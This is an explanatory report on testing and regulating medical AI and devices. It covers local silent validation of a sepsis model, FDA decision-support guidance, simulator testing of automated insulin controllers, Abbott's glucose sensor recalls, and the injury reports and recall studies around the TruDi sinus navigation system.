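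The Mass General Brigham study is a good example of local validation because the hospitals tested the model before any clinician saw a score.

1. They matched each input the model needed to the equivalent field in their own records.
2. They trained the model on about 250,000 visits from early 2023.
3. From March to August 2024, the model calculated scores every 15 minutes, but staff could not see them.
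4. The researchers reviewed 35 patient records to check that their computer queries identified sepsis correctly.
5. They measured accuracy by definition, hospital type, ward and patient group, and again using only scores from before treatment.
6. They compared possible thresholds by the cases found and the work created.

At a threshold of 9, the model flagged 82% of Sepsis-3 cases and 21% of all visits. Across the nine hospitals, that would have been about 250 patients a day, of whom roughly 220 did not have sepsis. A hospital can use figures like these to judge whether it has enough nurses to respond to the alerts.

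A silent test can't show how staff would react to the alerts, but it prevents the alerts from changing the outcomes used to judge the model. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as a case only if a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics. If a live alert prompts those orders for someone who isn't infected, the false alarm can be counted as a correct prediction. Live alerts can also lead to treatment that prevents sepsis, which makes a useful alert look like a mistake.

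Monitoring has to continue after launch, and small hospitals will find it hardest. The Mass General Brigham researchers recalculated the AUC every week, with about 240 sepsis cases a week, and found no decline over the study period. The group's two smallest hospitals each had about two cases a week, far too few to detect a fall in accuracy quickly. Such hospitals can at least track the share of patients with an alert and the share with missing test results, neither of which requires knowing who had sepsis. They also need someone with the authority to switch the alerts off, as Michigan did.

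### Which software counts as a device

Nobody may be legally obliged to do any of this. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes how the agency now interprets the four conditions for this exclusion. In outline, the software must:

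- not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment;
- display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
- support a health professional's decision without replacing the professional's judgement;
- let the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software for time-critical decisions failed the third condition. This was sensible, because a doctor with only minutes to act can't easily check a recommendation. The agency removed that statement in January 2026, and lawyers and consultants disagree about the effect. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* concludes that more software can now avoid being classed as a device. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* calls a similar reading wrong, because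 the FDA still classes time-critical software as a device in several of its examples. According to the training organisation CITI Program, those examples include sepsis alerts.

The examples support the second reading more strongly for a program that sounds an alarm than for one that only displays a sepsis score in a list of patients, though both could use the same model and make the same errors. The FDA will also ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to The National Law Review. Still, Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulation, because many earlier policies remain.

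If software falls outside the definition of a medical device, its maker doesn't need 510(k) clearance or De Novo authorisation. Device law then doesn't require the maker to test the software at an outside hospital, report its accuracy by patient group or check each update, and it doesn't require the hospital to validate it locally. According to the four-system study, hospitals often skip local validation of sepsis tools. FDA guidance is also not legally binding, and the 2022 version appeared after hospitals had been using Epic's first model for years.

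Regulators can review sepsis software before it is sold. Healthcare Innovation's *Could an Effective AI Sepsis Tool Soon Be Widely Commercially Available?* (2024) describes a study of a tool that the FDA had authorised. A reviewer might well have questioned Epic's use of billing codes and antibiotic orders. But a single review before sale would not have been enough for the revised model, because each hospital that tunes it creates a slightly different version, which only that hospital can test on its own patients.

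## Automated insulin dosing: testing on simulated patients

An automated insulin system gives the drug itself, often while the patient is asleep, whereas a sepsis alert has no effect until a nurse or doctor responds. Most users have type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose (sugar) out of the blood. Too little insulin lets glucose climb, which can make them seriously ill, and too much can lower it so far that they have a seizure or lose consciousness.

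Developers can't give people dangerous doses of insulin to find out how a system responds, so they test the system on simulated patients first. Since 2008 the FDA has accepted one such simulator in place of animal tests. Developers can use it to run tests that no hospital would allow, but it leaves out some ordinary conditions, including exercise.

### A loop with two delays

A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes. A program called the controller predicts future glucose levels and chooses a dose, and a pump delivers the insulin under the skin. Users of most current systems still have to enter their meals so that the pump can give extra insulin.

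The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, where the level lags behind that in the blood. Simulators commonly assume that the sensor's value moves towards the blood value at a rate proportional to the gap between them. If blood glucose falls steadily by 2 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) a minute and the lag is 10 minutes, the sensor will read 20 mg/dL too high.

Insulin also acts slowly. It takes time to pass from under the skin into the blood, then keeps working for hours, and the pump can't remove it. If the controller has given too much, it can only stop giving more, though the user can eat sugar if awake.

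### Which controllers learn

Many controllers follow fixed rules that engineers wrote and are not AI. One common type, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, responds to how far glucose is from its target, how much that gap has added up over time, and how fast glucose is changing. Another, model predictive control, uses equations to forecast glucose and choose a dose. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* explains that forecasting helps offset the two delays, whereas a PID controller only reacts.

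The table draws on a 2024 review, *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes*.

| System | Method | Does it learn from data? |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 670G, 770G and 780G | PID, allowing for insulin already given | Fixed control rules |
| Control-IQ | Prediction, with preset background doses and correction factors | Fixed control rules |
| Omnipod 5 | Prediction, with a background dose based on recent daily insulin use | Updates a setting from the user's data |
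| CamAPS FX | Prediction, with changing estimates of how the user responds to insulin and food | Updates several estimates from the user's data |
| DBLG1 | Prediction combined with expert rules and machine learning | Yes |

Omnipod 5 and CamAPS FX adapt to their users, but updating a number in an equation is not necessarily machine learning. Only the DBLG1, from the French company Diabeloop, clearly uses machine learning. Outsiders can't check these descriptions closely because, as *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* notes, companies keep the details of their algorithms secret.

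### A correction dose from a wrong reading

Suppose a person's target is 110 mg/dL and each unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL. The sensor reads 180, but their true glucose is 120.

1. The reading is 180 − 110 = 70 mg/dL above the target.
2. The correction dose is 70 ÷ 50 = 1.4 units.
3. That dose lowers glucose by 70 mg/dL, from 120 to 50, which is dangerously low.

The right dose was 0.2 units. If the correction factor of 50 is accurate, the person's glucose ends up 60 mg/dL below the target, the same amount by which the sensor read too high.

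The correction factor can also be wrong, because exercise strengthens insulin's effect. The next table shows the glucose levels that the same 1.4 units would produce in someone whose sensor reads 180.

| | Sensor correct | Sensor reads 30 mg/dL too high |
|---|---|---|
| One unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL | 110 | 80 |
| One unit lowers glucose by 75 mg/dL | 75 | 45 |

Either error alone leaves the person's glucose above 70 mg/dL, the level below which it is usually considered low, but the two together cause a dangerous low.

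Real controllers have safeguards that this calculation leaves out. They account for insulin that is still working; otherwise, a second reading of 180 an hour later could trigger another 1.4 units. *Intelligent Insulin vs. Artificial Intelligence for Type 1 Diabetes* explains that Control-IQ can reduce or block background insulin and spaces its automatic corrections an hour apart. The MiniMed 670G also limits how much insulin it delivers.

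Stopping the background insulin offsets the dose only slowly. By a common rule of thumb, a correction factor of 50 suits someone who uses 1,700 ÷ 50 = 34 units a day. If half of that is background insulin, the pump gives about 0.7 units an hour and would have to stop for two hours to offset the 1.4-unit dose. The controller also has to detect the problem before it can respond. If the sensor still reads 180, nothing triggers a stop, and only the limits that don't depend on the reading protect the user.

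### Three hundred virtual patients

The best-known simulator comes from the University of Virginia (UVA) and the University of Padova. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, describe a model that follows food through the stomach and gut, and insulin from the skin to the blood and liver. At each moment it updates the glucose in the blood:

change in blood glucose = glucose from food + glucose from the liver − use by the brain and red blood cells − loss through the kidneys − net flow into other tissues

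Insulin reduces the amount of glucose the liver releases and increases the amount that muscle and fat take up. The original simulator had 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each virtual patient has a different set of values for 26 parameters, such as sensitivity to insulin, so the same meal and dose could leave one patient's glucose steady and send another's too low.

The simulator also adds sensor errors. Kovatchev and colleagues compared these with the errors of 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients. Errors exceeded 30 mg/dL in 2.3% of real readings and 2.8% of simulated ones. The match is good, but the comparison grouped all errors above 30 mg/dL together, so it can't show whether errors of 60 mg/dL, as in the dose example, were equally realistic.

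In January 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. Three months later, it allowed a trial in people solely on the basis of simulated tests. The argument was that 300 varied virtual patients could represent the differences between people better than a few animals could. But the simulator's developers stress that good simulated results don't guarantee good results in people, and that clinical trials are still necessary.

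The simulator also runs a day of automated dosing in under two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, so one computer could put all 300 patients through 100 different days in less than 17 hours. Testers can vary the sensor, the pump, and the size and timing of meals. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes similar tests on a simulator from Cambridge, including lost sensor data, large calibration errors and wrong estimates of the carbohydrate in a meal. Testers using the Cambridge simulator can also leave a meal unannounced, so that the patient misses the dose for it. Roversi, Camerlingo and colleagues used simulated trials to rank such mistakes by patients according to how much they contribute to low glucose.

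Simulation allows tests that would be too dangerous to run on people. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a pump that jammed at its maximum rate of 150 units an hour and emptied its 300-unit reservoir. Blood glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes in a simulated patient who was very sensitive to insulin, but took more than two hours to fall that far in one with low sensitivity. Engineers could use these times to decide how quickly an alarm has to sound.

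### What the virtual patients don't do

The first version of the simulator underestimated how often patients had low glucose, the main danger of too much insulin. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) report in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* that low glucose was much more common in trials of automated dosing in people than in the simulator. A controller could therefore have looked safer on virtual patients than it was.

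*The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes the repair. In the 2013 version, insulin works more strongly as glucose falls below the patient's usual level, and the body releases glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The paper also explains how the developers created the original virtual patients. They had reliable data on how the parameters vary together only for adults without diabetes, so they adjusted the averages to represent type 1 diabetes. They then adapted the adult data to create 100 virtual children, who were more sensitive to insulin than the adults, and virtual adolescents, who were less sensitive.

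For the 2013 version, the developers rejected virtual patients whose combination of parameters was too far from the average. This removes patients who could not exist, but it could also remove some who resemble rare real people. Discarding improbable traffic scenarios can hide a real danger in the same way.

Both versions also left out the effect of time of day. The same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and dinner, although real people's sensitivity to insulin changes during the day. The FDA had accepted both versions only for single-meal tests. *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) added these changes in sensitivity and a rise in glucose overnight.

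Other conditions remain difficult:

- **Exercise.** The standard simulator does not model it, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*. Researchers in Oregon built a separate virtual population that exercises, using data from 20 real patients.
- **Illness.** An infection can raise a person's need for insulin for days. The equations published for the 2013 version have no term for it.
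- **Pregnancy.** Insulin needs change from week to week. A project described by the diabetes charity Breakthrough T1D aims to build a pregnancy version of the simulator.

Testers can imitate exercise by raising a virtual patient's insulin sensitivity for an hour, but the result is only as accurate as their guess about the size and timing of the change.

Using the same virtual patients repeatedly can inflate a controller's score, as reusing test images can for a diagnostic device. In *Multinational Study of Subcutaneous Model-Predictive Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus*, Kovatchev, Cobelli and colleagues (2010) tested a controller in people after designing it entirely on the 300 virtual patients. Reserving some virtual patients for a final test helps, but they are simulated with the same equations as the rest, so they cannot reveal an effect that the equations omit.

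Flaws in a simulator matter more for controllers that learn, because a program trained in the simulator can exploit them. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) describes an experimental controller that learns by trial and error, with a separate program that limits its doses. The researchers tested it on 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual children, which is a reasonable first step but far from enough to justify using the controller on a person.

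### From the trial to ordinary use

*Closed-loop therapy* summarises the pivotal trial of Omnipod 5 in children, and a 2025 study, *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics*, covers people who started the system in clinical practice. The usual measure of results is time in range, the share of the day when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

| | Pivotal trial | Clinical practice |
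|---|---|---|
| People | 112 American children aged 6 to 13 | Patients with widely varying glucose control |
| Earlier treatment | 89% used a pump and 96% a glucose sensor | Included people on daily injections |
| Comparison | The same children before and during 13 weeks of use | The same people before and after starting |
| Time in range | Rose from 52.5% to 68.0% | Median rise of 16 percentage points |
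| Low glucose | Time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.2% to 1.8% | People meeting the target of under 4% rose from 74% to 85% |

The children's glucose was in range for about 3.7 more hours a day, and they didn't spend more time with glucose that was too low. But the trial had no control group, so extra training and attention may explain part of the gain. A randomised trial of Control-IQ is stronger evidence that automated dosing itself helps. After six months, time in range was 11 percentage points higher with the system than in the control group.

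Omnipod 5's average gains were similar in the trial and in practice, which is encouraging, but they differed widely between groups. People whose long-term glucose had been highest gained 27 points, while those who already had good control gained 4. The first group had more room to improve, and some of them may have started during an unusually bad period and would have improved anyway. After the change, 65% of people still missed the target of spending more than 70% of the time in range.

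Users in ordinary care also choose settings that affect the doses. In the 2025 study, 61% selected the lowest available glucose target, 110 mg/dL, which leaves less room for sensor error than a higher target would. About 42% set the system to assume that insulin stays active for less than four hours. If that is too short for a user, the system will underestimate how much insulin is still working when it calculates the next dose.

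The UVA Center for Diabetes Technology's *Digital Twin Technology* (2025) describes a study in which users tried new settings on a simulated copy of themselves before changing their real ones. Their time in range rose from 72% to 77%. Simulated results can be misleading for a week of illness or hard exercise, though, if the copy's equations don't represent those conditions.

Trial volunteers may be unusually well prepared for a new system. In *Extended Use of the Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System in Adults*, all 75 French participants already used a pump, and 74 used an earlier Omnipod. Studies of existing users have a different bias because they leave out people who gave up on the system. *Insulin delivery characteristics and glycemic control in older adults* (2026) found that 97 MiniMed 780G users aged 60 to 90 spent 76% of their time in range and only 1.1% below it. They had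 used automated dosing for almost three years on average, so the result is weak evidence of how a frail 80-year-old would manage in the first month.

Time in range is also a poor guide to rare emergencies. The children's trial covered about 28 patient-years. Even if none had suffered a severe low in that time, the true rate could still have been as high as about one per child every nine years, by the rule of three.

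### Abbott's falsely low readings

In November 2025 Abbott told customers that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors gave readings that were too low. The fault was in the sensors, not in an AI system. According to the FDA's enforcement report, as republished by the recall website ItsRecalled, the cause was a manufacturing problem that could make carbon build up in the sensor. Abbott traced the problem to one production line.

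By 7 January 2026 the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The agency put the recall in its most serious class. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* reports that the recall covered about 3 million sensors in the United States and that all seven deaths occurred outside the country. The reports don't establish that the sensors caused every injury, and the FDA's notice doesn't give the number of injured people who used an automated pump.

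According to the FDA, the fault could affect treatment because people who believe their glucose is low may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin. With the settings in the dose example, someone whose true glucose is 250 mg/dL needs a correction of 2.8 units. If the sensor reads 110, the calculation gives zero. If it reads 65, the person may eat sugar, which raises their glucose further.

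An automated system could make the same mistake without anyone confirming the decision. Its main defence against low glucose is to stop the insulin, so a falsely low reading makes it stop when the person needs more. Stopping is a good fallback for a few hours at most, because people with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long.

Abbott had also recalled three lots of Libre 3 sensors in July 2024 for the opposite fault, readings that were too high. As in the dose example, this could lead users to take too much insulin. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* lists two injuries and no deaths.

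Testing a controller only with normal sensor errors would probably miss both problems. In the real sensors Kovatchev and colleagues studied, only 0.5% of readings were more than 30 mg/dL too low, so a simulator that reproduces that pattern will seldom produce a sensor that reads far too low for days. Testers have to add such a fault deliberately, test it on simulated patients with different insulin needs, and record how long the controller withholds insulin before it warns the user.

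The controller could compare the readings with its own forecast. If it has given little insulin and the user has just eaten, a reading that stays at 60 mg/dL is suspicious. But exercise can lower glucose unexpectedly, so the controller should not respond by giving insulin. It could prompt the user to do a fingerstick test, which measures glucose in a drop of blood and doesn't depend on the faulty sensor. Abbott and the FDA recommend the same check when a reading doesn't match the user's symptoms, but a sleeping user may not notice symptoms.

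Real use exposed the fault. Abbott's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2025), a letter to customers, attributes the discovery to user reports, but the company's public announcement the same day attributes it to internal testing. Both may have contributed. By 14 November, ten days before the letter, Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and all seven deaths.

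## Surgical navigation: what injury reports can and cannot show

Abbott told customers in a letter that user reports had revealed the faulty glucose sensors. Reports about TruDi, a system that guides surgeons operating on the nose and sinuses, are harder to interpret. Acclarent, which sells TruDi, added machine learning to it in 2021. The FDA then received far more reports of malfunctions and injuries, but the public evidence doesn't establish whether the AI contributed to any of them.

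### Locating an instrument inside the head

A sinus surgeon works through the nostrils and watches through an endoscope, a thin tube with a camera. The endoscope shows the surface in front of it but not what lies behind the bone. A navigation system displays an earlier scan of the patient's head, with an icon marking the tip of the instrument. TruDi's 2023 clearance summary, republished by the consultancy Innolitics, describes how this works:

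1. Staff load a CT or MR scan taken before the operation.
2. The surgeon touches the patient's face with a probe, and the software uses those points to align the scan with the head. This step is called registration.
3. A pad produces a weak magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip. The software calculates the tip's position from that current.
4. A tracker on the forehead lets the software allow for movements of the head.
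5. The system updates the position ten times a second.

Several of these steps can add error. In bench tests against a precise robot, the magnetic tracking was off by 0.55 mm on average. Registration errors can be larger, and they grow with depth. If the software aligns the tip of the nose perfectly but rotates the scan by 2 degrees, a point 80 mm further back appears 2.8 mm from its true position (80 mm × sin 2°). The tracker can also slip, and the scan still shows tissue the surgeon has removed.

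TruDi's accuracy specification is 2 mm root mean square, the square root of the average squared error. A system that just met this specification would sometimes be off by much more than 2 mm. If its errors followed a bell curve and were spread equally in every direction, about 8% would exceed 3 mm and 0.7% would exceed 4 mm.

TruDi's average error in simulated operations was 1.2 mm, better than its specification. An earlier summary on Innolitics lists averages of 1.1 mm for the previous version and 0.63 mm for the product before that. The FDA cleared the two later versions as substantially equivalent, without clinical data. The tests may have differed, and all three averages are within 2 mm, but the rising error looks like the gradual decline that is possible under a standard that compares each device with an earlier one.

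A few millimetres matter because the carotid arteries, which supply the brain, run beside the sinus at the back of the nose, often behind very thin bone. The roof of the sinuses is part of the skull base, and a hole in it can let fluid from around the brain leak out. *Skull-Base Surgery*, a review of navigation methods, warns that an error of millimetres can cause such a leak or catastrophic bleeding.

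Navigation nevertheless seems to help. The same review cites a meta-analysis in which the odds of a major complication were 64% lower with image guidance. Since surgeons are advised to use it for difficult cases, the true benefit could be larger than this figure suggests. The surgeon remains in charge, like the driver of a Level 2 car, but can't visually confirm that the display is right when the structure at risk is behind bone.

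### What the machine learning does

The 2021 software has two functions, according to Acclarent's launch announcement (2021). TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the scan so the system can alert the surgeon when an instrument approaches them. TruPath calculates the shortest path that doesn't cross bone. As the company describes them, neither function calculates where the instrument is.

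Most of the reported injuries allegedly involved errors in the displayed position of an instrument. The magnetic tracking or the registration could cause those errors without any involvement of the AI. But the AI could still contribute to an injury. If TruSeg drew the edge of a structure 3 mm too far away, the alert would come 3 mm too late even with perfect tracking. The new software could also have disrupted older functions, as Waymo's August 2025 release did, or made surgeons rely more on the screen.

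### The reports and the lawsuits

Reuters published the most detailed account in February 2026, which Tuoi Tre News republished as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). In TruDi's first three years or so on the market, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After Acclarent added AI to the device, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. These later reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025, including a leak of fluid from the nose, a punctured skull base and two strokes after damage to a major artery.

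Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. The same surgeon operated on Erin Ralph in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Ralph alleges that TruDi misdirected the surgeon. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent wanted AI partly as a marketing tool, ignored the surgeon's warning about unresolved problems, and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these claims. The 80% figure is hard to judge without knowing what it measured, because labelling 80% of arteries correctly is very different from matching 80% of an artery's outline.

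Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which has owned Acclarent since 2024, says there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi, its AI and the alleged injuries. Both suits were ongoing in February 2026, and no later ruling on the cause of the injuries is known.

One position fault is on record, and it led Acclarent to begin a recall in September 2023. The screen could show the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and does not mention AI. The fault affected two curette models used with one software update, so a test of the update with other instruments would have missed it. The fault probably doesn't explain the two strokes, since both patients had operations in which the surgeon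 widens the sinus with a balloon.

### Eight reports before, a hundred after

The rise in reports is too large to be chance. At the old rate, the roughly four years after the launch would have brought about 11 reports, not 100. But the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = operations × problems per operation × share of problems reported

The invented figures below show three ways in which reports could rise tenfold.

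| | Before | After: more operations | After: more operations and more reporting | After: a less safe system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 4,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Problems per 1,000 operations | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Problems | 40 | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Share reported | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Reports | 8 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Every "after" scenario produces 80 reports, even though the system is equally safe in the first three columns and five times as dangerous in the last. Nobody has published the number of TruDi operations, which is needed to calculate a rate, as mileage is for Waymo. The recall covered 141 units, but that doesn't show how often surgeons used them.

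Reporting habits may also have changed. In its 2023 recall letter, Acclarent asked customers to report any problems with the system and the curette. Lawsuits can also prompt people to report events they would once have ignored.

The FDA warns against using these reports to calculate rates, follow changes over time or compare devices. *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA's description of the public collection of reports, lists under-reporting, inaccuracies and lack of verification among the reasons. A report can summarise many events, and several reports can cover the same event. The database has fields for the model, the problem and the patient's outcome, but no separate field for the software version or for what an algorithm displayed.

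A report also doesn't show that the named device caused the injury. *Complications Associated with Microdebriders in Otolaryngology Procedures from 2011 to 2021* found fluid leaks and arterial injuries in reports on powered sinus shavers as well. If a surgeon guided by TruDi damaged an artery with a shaver, a report could name either product.

Investigation can greatly change what a set of reports seems to show. The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed rhythm, and that problems displaying data caused some of the other reports. That is the company's own conclusion, and it declined to explain each case fully.

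Despite these limits, a hundred reports are a good reason to investigate, and several independent descriptions of the same displacement would be useful evidence even without a rate.

### What data would settle the question

To explain an individual injury, investigators need to know what the surgeon saw. The system's log could show the displayed position, the registration quality, the AI's labels and any alerts. A scan after the operation could show where the damage was. If the display put the instrument 5 mm from the injury, the tracking or registration was probably at fault. If the position was right but the label for the artery was wrong, investigators would suspect the AI.

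For older operations, some of this evidence may not exist. TruDi's second version did not support archiving patient data. The FDA cleared the third version, which added this feature, in July 2023, after both strokes. Investigators could still run a patient's original scan through the same version of TruSeg and compare its labels with an expert's.

To learn whether the AI raised the overall risk, researchers would need records of every operation and every serious complication, including the software version and whether the AI was on. They could then compare hospitals that installed it at different times and adjust for the difficulty of the cases. If one operation in 1,000 causes a serious injury, they would need about 23,500 operations with the AI and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, far more than one hospital performs.

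Position errors are quicker to measure than injuries because they can be recorded even when no one is hurt. A surgeon can touch a piece of bone clearly visible through the endoscope and record how far the icon appears from that spot. A few hundred such checks before and after an update would reveal a general shift of a millimetre or two, though not a rare large error.

### Recalls among 950 devices

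Recalls are better evidence of a fault than unverified reports, because a company has acknowledged a problem. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%). There were 182 recall events, counting each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event, and 109 of these involved diagnostic or measurement errors.

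Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. One device can account for several events, and 96.6% of the devices had no recall in their first year, so this doesn't mean that 43% of devices fail within a year.

The comparison with other devices may also exaggerate the problem, because many AI-enabled devices are new. Suppose 100 devices have been on sale for five years, with one recall among them each year, so 20% of their recalls came in the first year. If we add 100 equally reliable devices that have been on sale for one year and have had one recall among them, two of the six recalls, or 33%, came in the first year.

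Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. This fits the reasonable view that better testing finds faults before sale, but the adjustment did not include whether a device has hardware, which can overheat or break. The invented figures below show how much that omission could matter.

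| | No clinical study | Clinical study |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware with software | 24 of 200 recalled (12%) | 6 of 50 recalled (12%) |
| Software alone | 2 of 100 recalled (2%) | 8 of 400 recalled (2%) |
| All devices | 26 of 300 recalled (8.7%) | 14 of 450 recalled (3.1%) |

Devices without a study have nearly three times the recall rate overall, though a study makes no difference within either type.

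The real figures have a similar pattern. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices. Companies had recalled 43 of them, including 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The recalled share was 12.1% for devices that combined hardware and software, and 2.1% for software alone. After adjustment for hardware and other features, devices whose public documents left it unclear whether there had been a clinical study had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with one. The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so it includes 1, which would mean no difference.

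A recall also depends on someone finding the fault. A company with many customers and good monitoring may recall more products than a careless one with few customers. A study missing from the public record may have been done but not published. TruDi fits the pattern of a recalled device cleared without clinical data, but a clinical study before clearance could not have found the curette fault, because the software update came later.

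Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing on 826 of the devices. Yet companies had recalled 22 of those, about half of all the recalled devices. The search may have missed some reports that used other names, but a lack of reports is clearly poor evidence that a device is working well.

### What the FDA has asked

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The agency wanted practical methods that people already use, including ways to detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs. *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, from In Compliance Magazine, lists the other topics, among them sources of data, how people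 interact with the AI, and what should trigger a response.

This kind of monitoring would suit TruDi better than waiting for injury reports. The maker could track the average registration error, how often surgeons correct the AI's labels, and the number of alerts per operation. A sudden change in any of these after an update would be visible within weeks. Engineers could then investigate the measure that had changed, although the change alone would not prove that patients were at risk.

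The FDA's request for comment, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*, imposed no duties. The agency wrote that it was seeking early feedback, not setting out proposed or final expectations. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA addressed monitoring again in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, which also imposes no duties.

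Monitoring also needs people who can interpret the results. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, according to Tuoi Tre News. Their work included checking whether a device's performance deteriorated over time. The health department replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other product and is still recruiting specialists.
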